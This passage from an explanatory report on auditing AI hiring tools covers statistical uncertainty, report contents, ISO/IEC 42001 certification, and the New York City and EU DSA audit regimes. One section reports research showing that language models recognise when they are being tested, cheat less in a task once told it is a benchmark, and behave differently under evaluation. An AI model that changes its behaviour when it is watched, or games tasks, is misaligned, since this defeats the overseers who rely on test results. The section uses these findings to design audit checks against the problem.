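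The numbers are small, however. The usual estimate of the uncertainty in the difference between two rates is its standard error:

√(0.20 × 0.80/1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the 5-point difference, runs from about −0.5 to 10.5 points. The data are compatible with no difference and with a gap twice the one observed. The ratio is just as uncertain, with an interval from about 0.53 to 1.07. Two more selections in the smaller group would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8.

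An auditor can report that the ratio is below the guideline and that the sample is too small to show whether the tool generally favours one group. It would be a mistake to conclude from this result that the tool discriminates, or to treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that it doesn't. The gap between 15% and 20% is what happened last year, so describing it requires no interval. The auditor needs an interval to draw conclusions about the tool's tendency, and so about next year's applicants.

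More data would help, mainly from the smaller group, which accounts for about 80% of the variance. With five times as many applicants in both groups and the same rates, the interval for the difference would run from about 2.5 to 7.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the interval for the ratio would still run from about 0.64 to 0.88, so even 6,000 applicants would not be enough to tell whether the tool's long-run ratio is below 0.8.

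Neither calculation explains the gap. The auditor still has to compare applicants with similar qualifications for the same jobs. The four-fifths guideline also has no special status under the AI Act.

### When a system recognises the test

Anyone who applies test results to real applicants assumes that the tool treats test cases and real applicants alike. This assumption is safe for a tool that adds up fixed points for skills and experience, but less safe for one built on a language model, because many language models can distinguish a test from real use.

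*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of 413 tests from records of 333 real interactions. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models did best. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

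Choosing an open model does not avoid the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and traced this ability mainly to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, rather than to model size. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

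Evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that invited cheating. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% against 53%). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

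Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. An auditor therefore cannot assume that tests make a system look better than it is, or correct the results by a standard margin.

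None of these studies looked at CV screening, so nobody knows how much the effect matters there. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why an auditor should still check for it. A system may behave differently in tests because it pursues some aim or because the test inputs look unusual, and test results alone cannot distinguish the two. Invented CVs that are all one page long and free of spelling mistakes would be unusual enough to change a system's behaviour.

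Several checks are within an ordinary auditor's reach:

- Build the tests from real applications, with suitable data protection, and send them through the normal upload form.
- Resubmit applications that the same version has already scored in live use. If the new scores differ by more than the tool's normal variation, the test conditions do not match real ones, whatever the reason.
- If the tool writes out its reasoning, count how often it mentions a test, both in the audit and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a new language model, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

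When a new version has no live results yet, the provider can adapt a method from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. The method reruns real conversations, with identifying details removed, on the new model. The CV provider would rerun recent applications on the new version.

If the checks reveal a difference, the auditor should limit the conclusion to test conditions or decline to give one. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Disclosing the problem alone is not enough. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema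 (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, so a reader cannot tell which way to adjust the results.

### What makes a finding expire

A finding can be out of date before the report appears. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators tested. The CV provider could have the same problem if the company that supplies its language model updates the model without notice. The provider's contract with that company should fix the model version or require advance notice of updates.

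A finding can also lapse when the applicants change, even if the software does not. For example, a new job board may bring in applicants whose CVs use a format the tool parses badly.

The auditor should therefore attach conditions to each finding, for example, "This result applies to version 4.2, for warehouse jobs at the two sites tested, until 30 June 2027 or until one of the events listed below." The date ensures that the finding expires even if nobody notices a change. The listed events should include changes too small to count as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

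| Event | Findings that lapse | Review before anyone relies on them again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model, its instructions or the scoring rules | All findings about scores | Rerun a fixed set of real applications, and repeat the full tests if the ranking moves by more than an agreed amount |
| The employer adds a country, a site or a type of job | None for existing uses, but none extends to the new one | Test a sample of the new applications |
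| The upload form or the source of applicants changes | Findings about lost data and differences between groups | Draw a new random sample and compare it with the old one |
| Recruiters start using the ranking differently | Findings about human oversight | Compare rankings with interview lists again |
| A complaint or incident contradicts a finding | That finding | Investigate, then confirm or withdraw it |

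This keeps the cost down, because one change does not invalidate the whole audit. It works only if the employer assigns someone to watch for the events and the provider has agreed to report those on its side.

Continuous monitoring covers the time between reviews. The employer might track the average score, the share of CVs with missing fields and the selection rate for each group. It needs to set the alarm limits carefully, because checking five measures every month makes 60 checks a year, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate about three false alarms a year. Requiring two bad months in a row before raising an alarm would remove most of these but delay the response to a real problem.

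Selection rates for small groups need to be measured over longer periods. If a group has 200 applicants a year, about 17 apply each month, and one extra selection moves that month's rate by six points. A running twelve-month total is more informative. However the alarms are adjusted, monitoring detects only changes. If the tool has always undervalued warehouse experience, the figures will stay steady and monitoring will not reveal the problem.

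### What the report should contain

Casper and colleagues conclude that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A report on the CV tool could open with a page giving this information.

| The report states | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and criterion | Do the selection rates of two groups of applicants differ by more than five percentage points? |
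| System and period | Version 4.2, two warehouses, twelve months to 30 November 2026 |
| Access | Scores and all applications, but not the model or its training data; 20 working days |
| Method | Comparison of selection rates, followed by 200 resubmitted applications to check that test scores match live ones |
| Evidence | The employer's own daily copies of the rankings; 1,200 of 1,200 applications included |
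| Result and uncertainty | 20% against 15%, a difference of 5 points, 95% interval −0.5 to 10.5 |
| Conclusion | Last year's gap did not exceed the limit, but the data do not show whether the tool will stay within it |
| Not examined | Causes of the gap, other sites, age and disability |
| Validity | Until 30 June 2027 or the first listed event |

The report should also identify the auditor and who paid for the audit, and list any findings the client disputes. If the client needs confidentiality, the auditor can remove trade secrets and personal data from the version outsiders see. That version should still state the limits on the auditor's access and the uncertainty in the findings, because outsiders can't judge the findings without them.

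Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a named person with authority to withhold the conclusion should sign it, even if AI did much of the work. They also want the report to give the auditor's false-alarm rate beside the detection rate if someone has measured how well the auditor finds faults. For example, the employer could plant 20 known errors among 500 rankings before the audit. Finding 18 of them is much less impressive if the auditor also flagged 300 of the 480 correct rankings.

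## What certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does and does not show

When a buyer asks a software vendor how it manages the risks of its AI, the vendor may send an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of an audit report. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. The certificate covers how the organisation runs its AI work and is not a test result for any product.

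### What the standard asks of an organisation

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, objectives, and staff with the time and skills to meet them. It must also carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct what goes wrong.

It must also carry out a risk assessment and an impact assessment. ISMS.online's *How Long Does ISO 42001 Take?* distinguishes the first, which concerns threats to the management system's objectives, from the second, which concerns the consequences for individuals, groups and society. For the CV-screening tool, the risk assessment might cover the departure of the only engineer who understands the scoring model. The impact assessment should cover the consequences for an applicant with a career gap whose CV is screened out before a recruiter sees it.

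An annex to the standard lists controls in nine areas, including data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. The company writes a statement of applicability, in which it records which controls it uses and why it leaves out the others.

The standard sets no pass mark for accuracy or bias, so the company chooses its own limits, as it does in a self-assessment under the AI Act. Preparing for certification need not take long. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* calls 90 days realistic for a company that already runs an information security system under ISO/IEC 27001, and four to six months usual for one starting from scratch. SureCloud is a vendor in this market, so these estimates may be optimistic.

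### From application to renewal

Certification follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all kinds of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces many clauses of both in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The company first proposes a scope, meaning the activities, products and sites it wants the certificate to cover. It must disclose which processes it outsources and whether a consultant helped build the management system. The certifier must check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The CV provider would struggle to leave out the team that trains the scoring model, but it could exclude a separate chatbot product.

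The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documentation and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They report any concerns, and the company gets time to deal with them. In stage 2, they interview people, watch them work and read a sample of records to check whether staff do what the documents require. The company knows the dates and the plan in advance.

Suppose the CV provider's procedure requires engineers to write down why they excluded any training data. The auditors pick eight datasets and find no explanation for two of them. They record this as a nonconformity (a failure to meet a specific requirement), together with the evidence. They are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution, because they would be auditing their own advice at the next visit.

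If a nonconformity is minor, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan for fixing it before issuing a certificate, so a newly certified company may still have known, uncorrected faults. The company must fix a major nonconformity, such as never having done an impact assessment, before it can be certified, and the certifier must verify the correction. If the certifier cannot verify it within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

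Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The first certificate normally starts a three-year cycle, with surveillance audits of representative areas in the first and second years and a full recertification audit in the third. Between visits, the company must report changes that could affect the management system, such as new owners, the loss of key technical staff or a wider scope. The examples in the rules do not include a new version of the CV tool, so the certifier might not hear about one until the next visit.

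### How many days the auditors get

ISO/IEC 42006 bases audit time mainly on the number of people whose work affects the AI management system. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from the audit firm Sensiba, gives the figures. Contractors and part-time staff count in proportion to their hours.

| People who count | Company that designs and deploys AI products | Company that only uses AI | Company with several roles |
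|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

If 30 of the CV provider's 40 staff count, the audit takes about 8.5 auditor days, or 11.5 if the certifier decides the company has several roles. That time has to cover the report and the auditors' own discussions. The annex has 38 controls, so even if the auditors spent all 68 hours of the shorter audit on them, they would have less than two hours for each. The certifier must schedule extra time for nonconformities that need follow-up.

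These hours are enough to find out whether a procedure exists and whether staff seem to follow it. They leave little time for testing the tool, which the rules do not require. The certifier must confirm that the company has identified the controls needed to address the risks it has assessed, so a good auditor might well ask why nobody compares the scores of older and younger applicants, but the audit team does not have to make that comparison itself.

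### What certifiers must show, and to whom

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 because the general rules did not cover what an auditor needs to know about AI. The new standard also tightens the rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do their internal audits, even under another name, and it may not outsource the certification work.

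Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience with AI systems. They also need at least 24 hours of audit training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know about bias, data quality and AI law, and be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

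One year of experience with AI systems is a modest requirement for an auditor who may have to question the engineers behind a scoring model. An audit team leader normally also needs experience with ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but because the profession is young, experience with information security audits can count instead for up to two years after 2025. A buyer who receives a certificate issued before 2028 could reasonably ask what the lead auditor had previously audited.

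Before the audit, the certifier must also ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material to do their job, the audit cannot start until they have access to it. This puts them in a better position than many private auditors, who learn about the gaps in their access halfway through.

Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers. In NABCB's procedure, the certifier notes where its own manual deals with each clause, and the accreditation body's assessors then mark whether it complies. This is a check of documents, but assessors can also sit in on an audit, and certifiers must require their clients to accept these observers. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explains that accreditation bodies also follow an international standard and recognise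 one another's work under reciprocal agreements.

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006 regulates who controls the auditor but does not address AI components that the auditor and the client share, or whether the client could have altered its records.

### Reading the scope of a real certificate

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it had received an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the certifier Schellman. The announcement listed four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several developers; Amazon Q Business, an assistant for office work; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not list SageMaker, the AWS platform on which customers build and train their own models. Companies add services to their certificates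 over time, so a buyer should check the current one.

Suppose the CV provider uses Textract to read CVs and a model on Bedrock to score them. It could truthfully tell the employer that its tool "runs on ISO 42001-certified services". The certificate would cover how AWS manages those services. It would leave out nearly everything that could put a warehouse applicant at the bottom of the list, including the provider's scoring instructions, its training data, its choice of threshold and how another company trained the model that Bedrock makes available.

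The provider's own certificate would be more relevant, but what it covers depends on how its scope is worded. A scope of "development and sale of the CV-screening service at the head office" includes the engineers, while "provision of customer support for AI products" does not. If contractors label training data at the company's second office, the buyer should ask whether the certificate covers that office.

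The certificate also has to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The buyer should ask for that document, because two companies with identical certificates may have excluded different controls. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. A badge reading "ISO 42001-certified CV screening" on the tool's login page is therefore misleading, even if the certificate is genuine.

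### The certificate and Article 17 of the AI Act

Much of the work for ISO/IEC 42001 would also be useful for the quality management system that Article 17 requires, since both need documented responsibilities, risk management and control over changes. But their purposes differ, so Europe wrote its own standard.

That standard was drafted as prEN 18286. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* traces the work to a Commission request in May 2023. Public consultation on the draft began in October 2025, and the standards bodies adopted the final text, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

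CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* reports that the draft defined "quality" as compliance with the law and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, not as customer satisfaction. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets the objectives and the certifier checks whether the company meets them. The auditors consider whether the management system helps the company meet its legal duties, but the general rules for certifiers state that such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

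| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 and EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI | Under Article 17, providers of high-risk systems |
| Main aim | Managing the organisation's AI risks and objectives | Complying with the AI Act |
| What it covers | The scope that the organisation proposes and the certifier accepts | Every high-risk system the provider places on the market |
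| Who checks | A certifier, if the organisation wants a certificate | The provider itself for the CV tool, a notified body for some biometric systems |
| Presumption of conformity | None | Available for the requirements the standard covers, though its exact legal reach is uncertain |

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the European Commission has not cited it as a harmonised standard. The Commission reviews the content of each standard against the Act before citing it, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that lets a company set its own objectives, was not written to pass that review. A certified CV provider therefore still has to compare its own procedures with Article 17.

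A provider that follows the European standard EN 18286 will have better grounds for saying that its procedures satisfy Article 17, but not for saying that its tool is accurate enough. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong.

Neither standard leads to a certificate for the tool itself. CEN-CENELEC prefer product certification for outside assessment of high-risk systems, which follows a different set of rules, ISO/IEC 17065. A product certifier could take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating work, but would still have to examine the product.

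### Do certified organisations perform better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term comparisons, so the best evidence comes from older management-system standards. It is moderately encouraging.

In a 2010 paper in *Management Science*, David Levine and Michael Toffel used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to compare those that had adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the sales, jobs and pay of those that survived grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

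Matching removes differences that the researchers can see, such as size and industry, but not differences in how good the managers were to begin with. The large gap in survival makes it hard to rule out that stronger companies were more likely to seek certification, because a company that expects to grow has more reason to pay for a certificate than one that is about to close.

In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 American facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash looked at pollution, an outcome closer to public harm. They found that facilities certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their pollution more than the others did. The result held after they allowed for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and tried to correct for the choice to seek certification. This is better evidence of a real effect, though such corrections always depend on assumptions.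 The facilities also had to measure and report their pollution anyway, whereas few companies count the good applicants their hiring software has hidden.

The difference between selection and effect matters more to some readers than to others. Suppose half of all vendors are well run, and those vendors are more likely to seek certification. Certified vendors would then be better run on average, even if certification changed nothing about their products.

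| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run vendors | 300, of which 30 have a serious fault | 200, of which 20 have a serious fault |
| Badly run vendors | 100, of which 30 have a serious fault | 400, of which 120 have a serious fault |
| Share with a serious fault | 15% | 23% |

An employer choosing between vendors would be right to prefer a certified one, even though the certificate prevented no faults. A vendor that sought certification to improve its tool would be wasting its money. Certification would also become a weaker sign that a vendor is well run if every large customer demanded it, because badly run vendors would then get certified too.

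### Certificates that should have raised questions

The ban on outsourcing in ISO/IEC 42006 addresses cases where the body that signs the certificate has not seen the site. In 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, after a local subcontractor had done the inspection. Only weeks later, in September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. A court later found that it was arson, but barred windows and locked exits had trapped the workers.

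Deception by the client is harder to prevent. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, certified its quality system. Auditors announced their visits, and staff hid the silicone before the auditors arrived. An AI company could just as easily fill in missing review records the week before a visit. Auditors might detect this if they check the dates in the underlying files.

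A buyer cannot repeat the audit, but the rules for certifiers suggest several cheap checks:

- Check that the certifier's accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001, and ask the certifier to confirm that the certificate is still valid.
- Ask how many auditor days the audit took. Two days for a company with 30 people in scope would be far below the figures in the table above.
- Ask for the dates of both stages. A certificate issued a few days after the company signed the contract leaves hardly any time to correct the problems found in stage 1.
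- Find out who sold the certificate. Certifiers may not market their work as linked to a consultancy's, or suggest that using a particular consultant makes certification faster or cheaper. A software package that promises a certificate from a "partner auditor" deserves suspicion.
- Ask to see the audit report. It should identify the auditors, the places they visited and the evidence for their findings. If it could describe any software company once the name is removed, the auditors may not have examined this one.

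The certifier has to keep the audit report confidential, so the buyer needs to get it from the vendor. The vendor may have good reasons to black out some passages, but if it refuses to show even the number and type of nonconformities, the buyer has only the certificate as evidence.

### When a certificate is worth asking for

Certification helps an employer compare ten vendors, because all of them have to meet the same requirements and the employer does not have to design the questions or judge the answers. An outside auditor also returns every year, which internal control does not require. For the vendor, one audit may replace many customer questionnaires.

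One objection is that the company proposes the scope, sets its own limits and pays the certifier. Another is that the auditors see a sample of its records on dates it knows in advance. A certificate can also do harm if a purchasing department treats it as approval of the product and drops its own tests. If the employer requires certification to bid, it may exclude a small vendor that spent the same money testing its tool with warehouse applicants.

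It therefore makes more sense to give credit for a certificate in a tender than to require one. A certificate can reasonably support an expectation that the vendor has someone responsible for complaints, keeps records of its changes and will follow a procedure when a customer reports a fault. The employer can check this before signing by asking the vendor to show how it handled the last serious complaint about the tool, with the names removed.

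## What independent audits have found and changed

Many firms now sell AI audits, but researchers have followed only a few audit schemes closely enough to learn what happened afterwards. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, the EU requires audits of very large online platforms, and Dutch auditors have examined algorithms that public bodies use. The strongest evidence comes from outside AI, from pollution audits at Indian factories. Researchers changed how the auditors were selected and paid, then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

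An extra assessment can find faults, let outsiders verify claims, get faults corrected, or cover matters that a conformity assessment leaves out. The schemes vary widely in which of these they achieve.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tools.

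The auditor compares the selection rates of sex and racial groups or, if the tool scores candidates, the share of each group that scores above the median. The impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

About five months after the law took effect, Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested what a job seeker could find out (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

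That is about 5% and 3% of the employers, but nobody can say how many of the others broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that describes a CV-screening tool's score as one of five equal factors would need no audit, even if another employer using the same tool did. An employer without a published audit might also not use such a tool, still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can confirm compliance but not non-compliance.

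The earlier study collected 13 different audit reports that employers had published, and 96% of the 386 impact ratios in them were above the four-fifths guideline of 0.8, according to Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing the Audits*. But employers with bad results have a good reason not to publish them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains the researchers' reasoning that a company's lawyers may consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The city fines employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

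The published results could be misleading. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If 48 of the employers with good results publish them but only 2 of those with bad results do, 96% of the published audits are good, compared with 60% of all the audits.

### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues later tried to collect every audit published under the law by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, after hundreds of hours of searching. The city kept no public register, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the old results. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of them used software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

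The audits often contained too little information to establish whether a tool was biased. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the results can depend on which groups they belong to. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 300 applicants in one group and 18 of 100 in another. The rates are 20% and 18%, so the impact ratio is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their group, and the tool selected 10 of them. If they all belonged to the second group, its true rate would be 28 of 200, or 14%, and the ratio would fall to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

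The method for scoring tools can also miss disparities among the top scorers, because it compares how often each group scores above the median. An employer with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 50. Men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while almost all of the top 50 were men, and the audit would still report a perfect ratio of 1. Some auditors also used test data instead of real applicants' results.

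In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), people from the auditing industry described trouble getting the data they needed. As in the CV example, the employer hires the auditor, but the software vendor usually holds the training data. These auditors also worried that vague rules would let companies choose flattering figures.

The audits can show how a tool treated real applicants, which internal control leaves out. But they give outsiders a weak basis for trust and require no corrections. Some employers may have repaired or dropped a tool after a bad result they never published. That would be a benefit, but no one outside those companies could count it, and Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

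### The state audits the city's enforcement

The city's consumer and worker protection agency enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. This approach was likely to produce few cases because applicants rarely know whether an employer used a tool the law covers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had received only two complaints in that time. When state auditors called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, staff misdirected three quarters of the calls.

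The best demonstration of what an independent audit can add under this law was an audit of the agency that enforces it, by state auditors the agency had not chosen. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to Langley (2026), in *NYC Local Law 144*, a reference page from a company that sells bias audits. The auditors did not prove each violation, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences of judgement.

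The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers can expect closer attention, but the promise is poor evidence of what the agency will do. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees but does not tighten the audit rules.

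Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Local Law 144, by contrast, does not make the discrimination itself unlawful.

### The EU's audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society and take measures to reduce them. Article 37 also requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

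The DSA has rules to protect auditors' independence. For example, an auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform still chooses the auditor. EY, Deloitte and KPMG were the auditors in 17 of the first 19 cases, according to Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

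The table shows the results of the first two rounds, mostly from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | Reports from 2024 | Reports from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 or 18, depending on the count | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 or none, depending on the count | 2 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
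| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two counts for 2024 come from KPMG's chart and an earlier Compact article, *From regulation to reality*. They probably differ because the article counted two reports without an overall opinion as negative.

Most services failed overall even though they met most of their duties, because under the European Commission's rules for these audits, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 60 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would fail at least one about 98% of the time. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform complies, and the conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

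### What platforms changed after the first round

The share of negative conclusions fell by almost half in a year. It fell from between 13% and 25% to zero for the rules on recommender systems, which choose what users see, and from about 26% to 5% for the ban on deceptive design. Several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether to avoid breaking the rules on profiling them.

Other results got worse. Platforms must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG also found little evidence that quick fixes to how platforms handle these reports would last.

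These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the audits. The second round included four new services, the companies had had another year to prepare, and the European Commission was investigating many of them. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) describes the Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million for X, and TikTok's binding commitments on advertising transparency. A platform under such pressure might have made the same repairs without an auditor. KPMG is also one of the main DSA auditors and employs all three authors, so both analyses come from a firm with an interest in the system's success.

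The percentages for the three types of conclusion add up to 100%, so they apparently exclude the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. An auditor who withholds a conclusion that would have been negative makes the figures look better.

The results can be unstable. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. A real decline that large within a year seems unlikely. Part of the change may come from KPMG's method, which applied the auditor's conclusion on a whole article to every duty in that article.

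### What researchers criticise

Albert read all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked paperwork when reviewing the duties on risks to society. They checked whether the platform had documented a process and listed a measure for each risk, but seldom whether it had judged the risk correctly. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching a feature that could have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but did not say whether the platform should already have done it for a particular feature.

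The auditors faced a difficulty because the law does not specify what counts as adequate protection of, for example, public debate. Most avoided making a subjective judgement. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises this reluctance to interpret the law, but finds some value in reports that disclose the benchmarks platforms set for themselves.

Solarova and Pecher (2026) looked at three technical subjects: profiling of minors, recommender systems and advertising based on sensitive data. They found inconsistent methods and too little technical depth, and proposed that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. This would test the platform's behaviour directly, much as matched pairs of CVs test a screening tool.

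Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, compared the platforms' first two sets of risk reports and found no meaningful development in how the platforms described and dealt with threats to elections and public debate. KPMG, however, saw risk assessments mature over the same period. Both findings could be true if platforms improved their procedures and documents without changing much of substance, which one would expect after audits that concentrate on procedures.

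### How X responded to a critical auditor

X, formerly Twitter, chose FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from data, but never provided it.

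The DSA requires a platform to respond to recommendations in a public report and to give reasons if it rejects them. X rejected FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was still investigating the same matters and might interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired another auditor, BDO.

BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditors have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO followed the group's advice and withheld its conclusions on the disputed duties. In the first round, auditors had also withheld conclusions on duties under investigation for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

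Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and X moved from the most critical auditor to one it could expect to say less. It would be unfair to conclude that X switched only to escape criticism, because the DSA does not require a platform to keep the same auditor and regular rotation can protect independence. The earlier audit found faults and informed the public, but it could not make X correct them, and X could choose its next auditor.

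FTI's later work for Pornhub had a similar limit. In the third round, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would endanger adults' privacy and push users towards less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument and found that Pornhub failed to protect minors for the second year running, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Not all of the 2026 reports were out by 1 December, so it is too early to compare this round's overall results with the earlier ones.

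The third round of audits also covers a code of conduct on disinformation for the companies that signed it, rules on giving researchers access to data, and guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their child protection measures with those guidelines. That gives auditors a firmer standard to test against, which may improve later audits more than another general call for independence would.

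### DSA audits and the AI Act

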